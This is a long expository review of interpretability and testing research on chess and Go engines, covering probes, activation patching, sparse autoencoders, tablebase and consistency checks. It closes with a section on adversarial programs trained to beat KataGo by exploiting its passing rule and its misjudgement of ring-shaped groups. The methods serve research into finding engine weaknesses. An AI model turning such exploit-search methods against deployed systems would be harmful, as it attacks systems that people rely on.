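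Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, assessed the same period before seeing the measurements, by looking at samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of the network. He thought the version from step 32,000 improved on the one from step 16,000 mainly in its understanding of material, and that the next improvement, up to step 64,000, was mostly in king safety. His judgement is useful support for the probes because he based it on the network's play rather than its activations.

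A second training run produced much the same pattern of concepts, but different runs did not always lead to the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), two of four trained networks gave 3...a6 a probability of at least 86%. The other two gave it less than 5% and gave 3...Nf6 about 90%. Both replies are good, so a network gained little in training by favouring one over the other. Someone who knew how DeepMind trained AlphaZero could therefore expect it to learn about king safety, but could not predict which of these moves it would play.

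McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe for king safety may be detecting something that usually goes together with it, or information about king safety that never affects the move. Changing one concept at a time would be a better test, but chess concepts are hard to separate. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from check, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king.

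### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by changing the activations instead of the position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela's policy network, which is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even without search.

The network is a *transformer*, the type of network used in language models. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and parts called *attention heads* move information between squares. The final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The team therefore suspected that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

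In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The team made a second version of the position with a small change on h6 that strongly affected Leela's choice of move. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, at a single layer, with those from the altered position. If the probability of the knight move falls sharply, the replaced activations contained information that the network needed.

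In the early layers, the effect was largest on h6, where the positions differed. In the late layers, it was largest on g6, where the knight lands. But in the middle layers, it was largest on h4, where nothing happens until White's second move.

The same pattern appeared across 22,500 puzzles. Patching the landing square of the player's second move at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a reduction of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes a move from 50% to 37%.

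Jenner and colleagues then looked for the route this information takes. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. A single number controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When the researchers set it to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

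Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece. Out of 360 heads, the team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, they took the heads for the piece making the second move and blocked only the information those heads carried away from its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a head with a narrower role, suppressing aimless knight moves, in Maia-3, a much smaller chess network.

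A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that the network computes later moves and uses them to choose the first.

The study by Jenner and colleagues does not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela could solve and a weaker network could not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The team tested for look-ahead along one line of play but did not test whether the network compares several.

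*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended earlier work by testing how far ahead a network looks and whether it considers alternative lines. Probes recovered some information about the seventh half-move, the player's own fourth move, but with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles chosen for their alternative lines, interfering with the squares in one line often made the network choose the first move of the other.

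The mechanism also depended on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first landing square and the player's next move went to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any one head had little effect. An explanation that works for one group of puzzles may therefore fail for another, even if both look equally tactical to a chess player.

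### Features that nobody listed in advance

Probes can find only what someone thinks to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead tries to rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called *features*, using only a few for each position. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the basic aim as making this as small as possible:

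$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-D\mathbf{f}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0.$$

The activations are $\mathbf{h}$, the dictionary is $D$, and $\mathbf{f}$ lists how much of each feature to use. The first part measures how badly the features reproduce the activations, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every feature used. Researchers then examine the positions in which a feature is active and try to say what it represents.

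Researchers usually still use human labels to check a dictionary, because it can reproduce the network's activations accurately even if its features mean nothing in chess. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes dictionaries of 16,384 features for Maia-2, a network trained on human games, and evaluates them partly by how well single features match 93 labelled chess concepts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used autoencoders on models of chess and Othello, at layers where probes had already recovered many properties of the board.

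In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down every layer of BT4, a newer Leela network, into sparse features. For a selection of these features, they wrote a rule describing what each seemed to represent, then tested it by measuring *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of a feature's activity that fits its rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

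| What the feature seems to represent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The enemy queen threatening mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features match their descriptions very well, but the tactical ones do not. The last feature in the table is usually inactive even when the enemy queen is threatening mate, perhaps because the network divides such threats into finer types than the rule does. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The sparse features averaged 4.15 or 3.73, depending on the part of the network they came from, while individual neurons averaged 2.05. Some features were still hard to interpret.

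The team's main example is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred capturing the knight with a pawn, at 35.8%.

Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares covered by an enemy rook. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. The network therefore used roughly the fact a chess teacher would point out, that the rook defends g7 but not h7.

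They also found that the network gave the mate a lower probability because of White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. The probability rose to 91.7% when they removed the pawn, and to 90.6% when they left it on the board but switched off the feature that marks it. They concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defensive considerations connected with the pawn.

This explanation is good because it identifies a cause and shows what would have happened without it. But it covers only one position, and the team found it after seeing the network prefer the wrong move. A chess player who knew every feature in the table above would still have had little reason to suspect the pawn on g2.

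### Right moves that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found a similar conflict between attack and safety in thousands of positions. They used the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, in a study they have since revised and extended. They switched off all the layers after a chosen point and sent the result straight to the policy output. This method, the *logit lens*, gives the move the network would favour if its calculation ended there.

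Later layers mostly play better chess than earlier ones. In a tournament between the layers, the unprocessed input had a rating of 351, layer 11 had 1117, layer 13 had 1670 and the full network had 2268. These ratings can be compared only with each other, but they show that much of the network's strength comes from its last few layers.

The same layers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of what they call *forgotten puzzles*, in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the full network chose another. They found the same effect in several other Leela networks.

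In one of them, Black's queen is on h3. Capturing on f1 with check gives up the queen but forces checkmate. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black behind by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The table gives the probability of the winning capture and of two queen retreats.

| Point in the network | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
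| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

At layer 12, the capture is the clear favourite. By the end of the network, both retreats and a quiet rook move (13.3%) have overtaken it.

The network had still looked ahead and computed much of the solution, but something else in its last layers outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the attention head in layer 12, setting the same kind of transfer to zero. The capture's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%, so information about the later move was still supporting it. Across the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved.

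### Testing the preference for safety

To find out what that was, the team measured which chess concepts each layer favoured. They again used terms from Stockfish 8. If move $m$ changes a term by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives that move the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference is the average change:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m.$$

Suppose an attacking move lowers a player's king safety by 40 hundredths of a pawn, while a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, that layer's preference is +2.

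Early and middle layers of Leela's network favoured moves that created threats or exposed the enemy king. The late layers shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This could have been just another correlation, so Sandmann and colleagues tested it by *steering*. They calculated which change to the activations would make the opponent's threats affect the final output less, then added that change at layer 13. They calculated its direction from positions in ordinary play, not from the puzzles.

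With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, raising its share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Changes in random directions had much less effect. The team had chosen the strength of the change using the general set, not the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

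This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety causes many of the errors. The preference does not account for all of them, since more than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles remained unsolved. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore answers the network had dropped. Stockfish's terms are only substitutes for whatever Leela's network represents, and the team does not know exactly how the last layers produce the override.

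A preference for safety is probably useful in most games, but the winning move in a chess puzzle is often a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in self-play on the forgotten puzzles to check whether Leela's training objective would have rewarded the wrong moves. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training would have pushed the policy output toward it if these positions had come up.

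Leela's habit of delaying wins that were already certain followed from its objective, but the override does not. The policy output's objective favors the right move in these puzzles, so someone who read it would have no reason to expect the error.

### What search changes

All these percentages describe the network without search, but Leela normally plays with search. In the puzzle with the queen on h3, the value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture on f1 and a 98.9% chance of losing after the retreat to c8. On the scale from −1 to +1 that Leela's search uses, the capture scores about +1.00 and the retreat −0.99. Once the search has tried the capture even once, its high score strongly favors trying it again.

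The policy output still matters because the search may take a long time to first visit a move with a low probability. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela recovered forgotten puzzles if it searched enough positions, but it needed more search with the final layer's policy output than with the previous layer's. For puzzles that the network already solved, the final layer made the search more efficient. Removing that layer would therefore fix some errors but lose good moves elsewhere.

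An analyst who studied the capture on f1 only up to layer 12 would have found working look-ahead and wrongly predicted that the network would capture. Sandmann and colleagues themselves warn that finding a mechanism in a network is not enough to predict its behaviour. Even an analyst who knew about the override could have been wrong about the engine's move if they ignored search.

These findings also come from positions the researchers selected. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that Leela solved, Lin and colleagues began with a position in which the network rated the wrong move higher, and Sandmann and colleagues chose puzzles based on the layers' outputs. In each case, the researchers ran the network before explaining its move. Their explanations are partial, though convincing interventions support some of them. None of these teams tested whether its findings could predict a network's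 moves in a new sample of ordinary positions, so nobody has yet shown that such methods can be used to predict moves in general.

The work supports a limited prediction about how Leela fails. When Leela has very little time to search, it should sometimes choose a safe move over a winning sacrifice, even though its network has already computed much of the winning line. Anyone can test this on new puzzles by giving Leela progressively more time and recording when it switches to the sacrifice.

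## Tests against known answers and logical rules

Anyone who can run an engine can test it without reading its code or weights, as long as they know the right answer or know that two of the engine's answers must agree. These tests work the same way on hand-written and learned evaluations. They are most useful for predicting failures, because they produce lists of positions that the engine gets wrong.

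### Endgames with known results

A *tablebase* gives the correct result of every position with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) explains that programs build one by working backwards from finished games to the positions that lead to them. Public tablebases go up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win counts as correct, so Leela's tendency to delay its wins doesn't count against it in this test.

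*On the Road to Perfection?* compares Leela's moves with tablebases in millions of positions with three or four pieces. The researchers used a weak network, taken after 60 updates from random weights, and a strong one from 2021. They ran each network alone and with a search of 400 simulations. The table shows the number of mistakes in four of the endgames.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak with search | Strong network alone | Strong with search |
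|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

When each side had one pawn, the weak network without search made mistakes in 10% of positions, and the strong network without search made mistakes in 0.4%. With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 11,000 positions.

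The remaining mistakes were more frequent in rarer types of position. With queen against rook, where only 3.4% of positions were draws, the strong network alone chose wrongly in about 2% of the drawn positions and 0.15% of the won ones. The researchers also sorted positions by the number of half-moves to mate, and found more errors at lengths that few positions share. This suggests that Leela does worst on the types of position it has met least often. The researchers did not count how often each type occurred in Leela's training games, so this explanation is still a guess, but it could be checked.

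A little search can also replace a right move with a wrong one. In one position, a pawn move to d4 wins and a king move to b3 only draws. The policy output was slightly higher for the pawn move, at 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value output was higher for the king move, at 0.146 to 0.105. Leela chose the king move with up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move only from about 2,700. To predict Leela's move here, you would need to know how long it would search.

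*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish 15.1 and some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. The team used a rating of 2850 for both engines. If they set it through Stockfish's handicap mode, which adds random mistakes, that mode caused some of Stockfish's errors.

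When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish without search threw away the win about five times as often when White was attacking the pawn (0.39% of positions) as when the pawn was safe (0.08%). This would surprise a chess player, because capturing the pawn leaves Black with only a king. In six of the seven other endgames examined this way, mistakes were less common when a pawn was under attack. The test did not show what causes the extra mistakes in the queen-and-rook endgame.

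Human mistakes in simple endgames follow a pattern that Anderson and colleagues could write down. Suppose a position has $n$ legal moves, of which $b$ are mistakes, and a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any one good move as any one bad move. The chance of a mistake is then

$$\frac{b}{c(n-b)+b}.$$

The best fit for $c$ was about 15 for amateurs on an internet chess server and about 100 for leading tournament players. If half the legal moves are mistakes, the amateurs make one about 6% of the time and the tournament players about 1%. The share of legal moves that were mistakes predicted errors better than the player's rating did. The same calculation for Leela would show whether it also errs more often when more of the legal moves are mistakes.

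### A mate that Leela missed

Composed puzzles also have known answers, and they can involve more pieces than a tablebase covers. Gijs van Breukelen composed *Plaskett's puzzle* in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when the grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In a corrected version, White forces checkmate in 15 moves. White is already behind in material, but starts with a knight check and soon gives that knight away.

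In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela. Stockfish found the mate after searching about 1.9 billion positions in 24 minutes. The mate is 30 half-moves deep, but Stockfish did not find it until it had reached a nominal depth of 37, because its search rules shorten lines that begin by losing material.

After searching 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and still scored the winning check as more than five pawns worse for White. Maharaj and colleagues found that 92.5% of those positions followed a different knight move and only 7.4% followed the right one. The policy output had given the two moves probabilities of 15.8% and 7.4%.

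Once the team had played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. In the original search, about 4.4 million of Leela's 60 million positions (7.4%) came after the right move, so it may have been close to finding the mate. It mostly searched other moves because the sacrifice gains nothing until the search reaches the mate.

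The two engines run on different hardware, so the team compared their speeds with those in a computer championship. By that standard, the team had given Leela about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. The result comes from only one puzzle, chosen for its difficulty. It also doesn't test hand-written evaluation, because Stockfish 14 used a neural network by default. The engines differed mainly in how they divided their search among the moves.

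Leela has missed mates in real games as well. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a game against Stockfish 12 in which White had a forced mate in five. The policy output gave the correct rook move 16.5% and a rook check 35.9%, and Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. Someone who knows how Leela searches can therefore expect it to have trouble with wins that begin with an unlikely-looking move and show no benefit until the end.

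### Why self-play has trouble with Nim

Zhou and Riis were mainly interested in Nim, a game with a complete mathematical solution. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

If every heap holds a single counter, nobody has any real choice, and the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. Whether a number is odd or even is its *parity*. For larger heaps, write each size in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move is losing if every column has an even number of ones, and winning otherwise. Zhou and Riis started their smallest game with these five heaps:

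| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd, so the first player is winning. Taking the whole heap of nine makes every column even.

A person can apply this rule in a minute, but a neural network has great difficulty learning it from examples. Training adjusts a network in small steps towards clues that are right more often than not. Chess has many such clues. For example, someone who can see only half the board, with an extra white queen on it, can guess that White is winning and will usually be right. Parity has no partial clues of this kind. Someone who sees ten single counters, and doesn't know whether an eleventh is hidden, can't tell who is winning. Self-play makes learning even harder because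 weak players often lose won positions, so many early training examples are labelled with the wrong result.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on games with five, six and seven heaps. The value network could tell won positions from lost ones about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than guessing. The programs' ratings against their own earlier versions still rose, although the rise eventually stopped with seven heaps, so a developer who watched only the ratings could have missed the problem.

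Even the five-heap program had large gaps, although the whole game has only 3,840 positions. In the starting position, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. After two counters are removed from the heap of seven, the winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the program gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. It had not found the winning move after more than 4 million simulations.

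Two control experiments tested whether parity caused the network's errors. The first replaced the network with a lookup table that had a separate entry for each position. In the five-heap game, the table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

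These are good controls, and the second is especially convincing because the board and the network stayed the same. The first is less clear-cut because the lookup table was hardly better than the network at judging who was winning. Zhou and Riis used one kind of network and modest training, and they do not claim to have proved that self-play cannot master Nim.

Chess also has problems of this type, such as endgames in which whoever has to move loses. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy output gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning move, but its value output rated the winning move as winning, and the search switched to it after examining a few positions. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, likewise found that search hides faults in the policy and value networks of AlphaZero-style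 programs.

Nim is a rare case in which researchers can use theory to make a good prediction of failure before training a program. They need to know how networks learn and what the game requires, but not the individual weights.

### Two answers that cannot both be right

Most chess positions have no tablebase entry or composer's solution. A *consistency check* needs neither, because it compares two of the engine's answers with each other. Suppose an engine scores a position +0.6 and then scores an equivalent position −0.1. Both positions have the same true value, so at least one score is wrong by at least 0.35, half the difference between them, though the check does not show which one.

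Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such rules to chess engines:

- Forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Turned boards. Without pawns or castling, directions on the board do not matter, so rotating or reflecting the position should not change the evaluation.
- Swapped sides. If White and Black exchange positions, along with the turn to move, the player to move should get the same evaluation.
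- Recommended moves. Playing the move that the engine itself considers best should hardly change the evaluation.

Leela ran 400 simulations per position in these tests, enough to play at a superhuman level. The turned-board tests used randomly generated positions with eight pieces, and the tests of the other rules used middlegame positions from master games. The table gives the share of positions in which the two scores, on Leela's scale from −1 to +1, differed by more than a given amount.

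| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boards | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some would have lost a game. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, it put the chance at zero because White could force mate. Turning the board caused the most failures, but it is the least natural test because it uses positions without pawns, which seldom occur in master games.

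With a single simulation, Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 after the recommended move in 11.2% of positions. This fell to 0.2% with 400 simulations and 0.03% with 3,200. Failures became steadily rarer with more search, but did not reach zero at the smaller thresholds.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. They used a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest inconsistencies, then mixes and alters them. With 1,600 simulations, the search found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% of random positions, an estimate of how often such failures occur in the sample. The higher rates show how easily someone can find them on purpose. In Go, researchers have gone further and trained opponents to find failures.

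Consistency alone does not make a program good, as Samuel had recognised in his work on checkers. For example, an engine that scored every position as zero would satisfy all four rules.

### Stockfish's two evaluations

The same study directly compares hand-written and learned evaluation. Stockfish 15.1 still contained both, so Fluri and colleagues could run one engine with either. For a fair comparison, they first adjusted the number of nodes (positions searched) until each version was about as strong as Leela with 400 simulations. The learned version needed about 81,000 nodes and the hand-written one about 4.1 million. They then ran the hand-written version again with only 81,000 nodes.

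The table shows how often the evaluation changed by more than 0.25, after conversion to a scale from −1 to +1.

| Rule | Learned, 81,000 nodes | Hand-written, 4.1 million nodes | Hand-written, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Swapped sides | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Turned boards | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the hand-written version was more consistent on every rule. With equal numbers of nodes, that advantage almost disappeared: the hand-written version was about level on recommended moves and swapped sides, failed twice as often on forced moves, and did more than three times as badly on turned boards. The first two columns alone are therefore not enough to conclude that rules written by people are more coherent than a trained network.

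Fluri and colleagues call this "slight evidence" that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. That wording is reasonable, because they did not test the learned evaluation with 4.1 million nodes, so these figures don't show how much it would have gained from the same search. They also used one formula to convert both sets of scores, so a difference in scale between the evaluations could account for part of the gap.

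The paper gives two figures for the larger search, 4.1 million nodes in the description of the set-up and 1.4 million in a later passage. The hand-written version searched roughly 50 times as many nodes as the learned one by the first figure, and roughly 17 times as many by the second.

The result on turned boards was probably poor because people often write terms that reward a piece for standing on certain squares. Shannon's list of candidate terms, for example, included advanced knights. Rotating the board by half a turn makes an advanced knight a backward one, so such a term changes the score even though the position is really the same. A reader of the code could foresee this kind of failure, but would have to run the engine to learn how often it still affects the score after the search.

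Stockfish's percentages are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish scores any sufficiently large advantage as a certain win, while Leela gives exactly +1 only when it has found a forced mate. This difference makes some of Stockfish's inconsistencies look larger.

### How much depth changes the result

Software testers call checks of this kind *metamorphic testing*. They use it when nobody knows the correct output, but the outputs for two related inputs must have a known relationship. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier metamorphic study of Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions. The study reflected boards, swapped colours and made other changes, and found noticeable inconsistencies for every rule it tested.

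*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) repeated that study. The researchers found the same inconsistencies under the original conditions, but they objected that the positions included randomly generated ones, endgames and checkmate problems, and that Stockfish had searched only 10 half-moves deep.

Hu and colleagues found Stockfish much more consistent when they used positions from real games, searched deeper and tried other versions of the engine. They also report that every position has a depth beyond which the inconsistencies disappear. Both studies can be right, because they tested the engine in different conditions. The first study is a fair description of Stockfish after a very short search, while the second is a better guide to what someone analysing a game will see.

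In the replication, as in Leela's results, search corrects many evaluation errors. Testers still need to look for rare failures, because equivalent positions may get consistent scores only at a depth the engine won't reach in a fast game. Two equivalent positions can also get the same wrong score.

Hu and colleagues used similar rules to test how six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluate chess positions. They rotated 500 positions without pawns, and each model's scores for the original and rotated versions were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. Stockfish 16.1 supplied the reference scores, but the team had first removed pairs on which Stockfish's own two scores differed by more than 0.8 of a pawn, so the experiment does not measure how consistent Stockfish 16.1 is.

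The 2023 failure rates are for Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29. Stockfish's evaluation has changed greatly since then, so the rates for version 19 could be higher or lower. Anyone can repeat the checks on version 19 with a list of positions and a short script. They should report results at several depths, because the replication found that whether an inconsistency appears can depend on the depth.

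## Opponents trained to find an engine's weaknesses

Consistency checks find positions that an engine misjudges, but the engine may never reach them in a real game. An opponent trained to beat the engine must start a normal game, lead the engine into a position it misjudges, and win from there. Researchers have built such opponents for the board game Go, and these opponents beat engines far stronger than any human player.

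In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Training against one fixed engine

KataGo is the strongest Go engine that anyone can download. It combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search and learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They changed AlphaZero's method in three ways:

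- The attacker played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it picked the reply with KataGo's policy network. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.
- The attacker began with random weights, so it first faced an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the team replaced that version with stronger ones and then gave KataGo more search.

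To show that the attacking program beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go, the team also tested it against people. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked as a novice in more than 2,300 games on a public server. No single rating scale can represent these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

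### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first attacker beat KataGo's network, playing without search, in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, territory with enemy stones still in it does not count. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86. People usually remove hopeless stones before counting, so this attack depended partly on a technicality. The team stopped it with a rule that kept KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

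The team repeated the training against KataGo with this rule, and the new attacker found a more serious fault. It places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game the team analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

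The attacker used 600 simulations per move. The table shows the attacker's results as KataGo's search increased. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 128 simulations KataGo is already stronger than any human.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Passing rule added | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
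| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last two figures could each be off by more than 10 percentage points, but the fall from 97% is clear. More search helps, though 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker also adapted to deeper search. From each of ten games won by an earlier version, the team took the last position where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 simulations, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. The final version had trained against more search and set traps further ahead. In its wins over KataGo at 10 million simulations, the capture came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also tested KataGo with a billion simulations on five positions from games it had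 lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

This resembles the horizon effect in hand-written engines. The attacker learned to push KataGo's loss beyond the moves its search examined, without anyone telling it how the search worked.

### Why self-play had not exposed the fault

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the forum thread *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from one neighbour and pass the sum to the next. This gives the right answer along a line of stones, but around a ring the total can return to its starting point and keep going. After two circuits, the network would count six liberties for a ring that has three, and so greatly overestimate its safety.

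Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly what happened. He had found that KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared if he edited a position to break the ring, even when the inner group remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in a position from a real game by changing the colour of one stone. This hardly affected the score and left the best next moves unchanged, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. These edits are good tests of whether the ring causes the error, because they changed so little else.

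Training should have corrected the count if it had often made KataGo lose. But Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. If an engine lost every such game against an otherwise equal opponent, instead of half of them, its expected score would fall from 50% to 49.95%, or by about a third of an Elo point. Ordinary testing, even on the scale of Stockfish's, would almost certainly have missed such a small loss. KataGo's opponents in training also shared the flaw and had no reason to build rings on purpose.

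Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's networks learn only from the games they play, and those games almost never included the positions that opponents exploited.

### What the developers had foreseen

KataGo's developers already knew that it had weaknesses of this general kind. *Updates and a New Run*, apparently posted in 2019 by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, lists large-scale fights and "blind spots of specific unusual shapes" as known weaknesses of Go engines. It suggests that self-play explores some strategies too little. The post mainly discusses a problem from 1713, often considered the hardest in Go, which earlier engines almost completely failed to analyze correctly. After a week of training in which about 70% of the games started from positions in the problem, KataGo seemed to analyze it well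 and proposed three new moves.

Developers had also found that Go engines often misread *ladders*, long chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move, and sometimes overlooked that a very large group was about to lose its last liberty. To fix these faults, Wu wrote code that works out ladders and liberties and gives the results to the network, but this didn't protect KataGo's rings.

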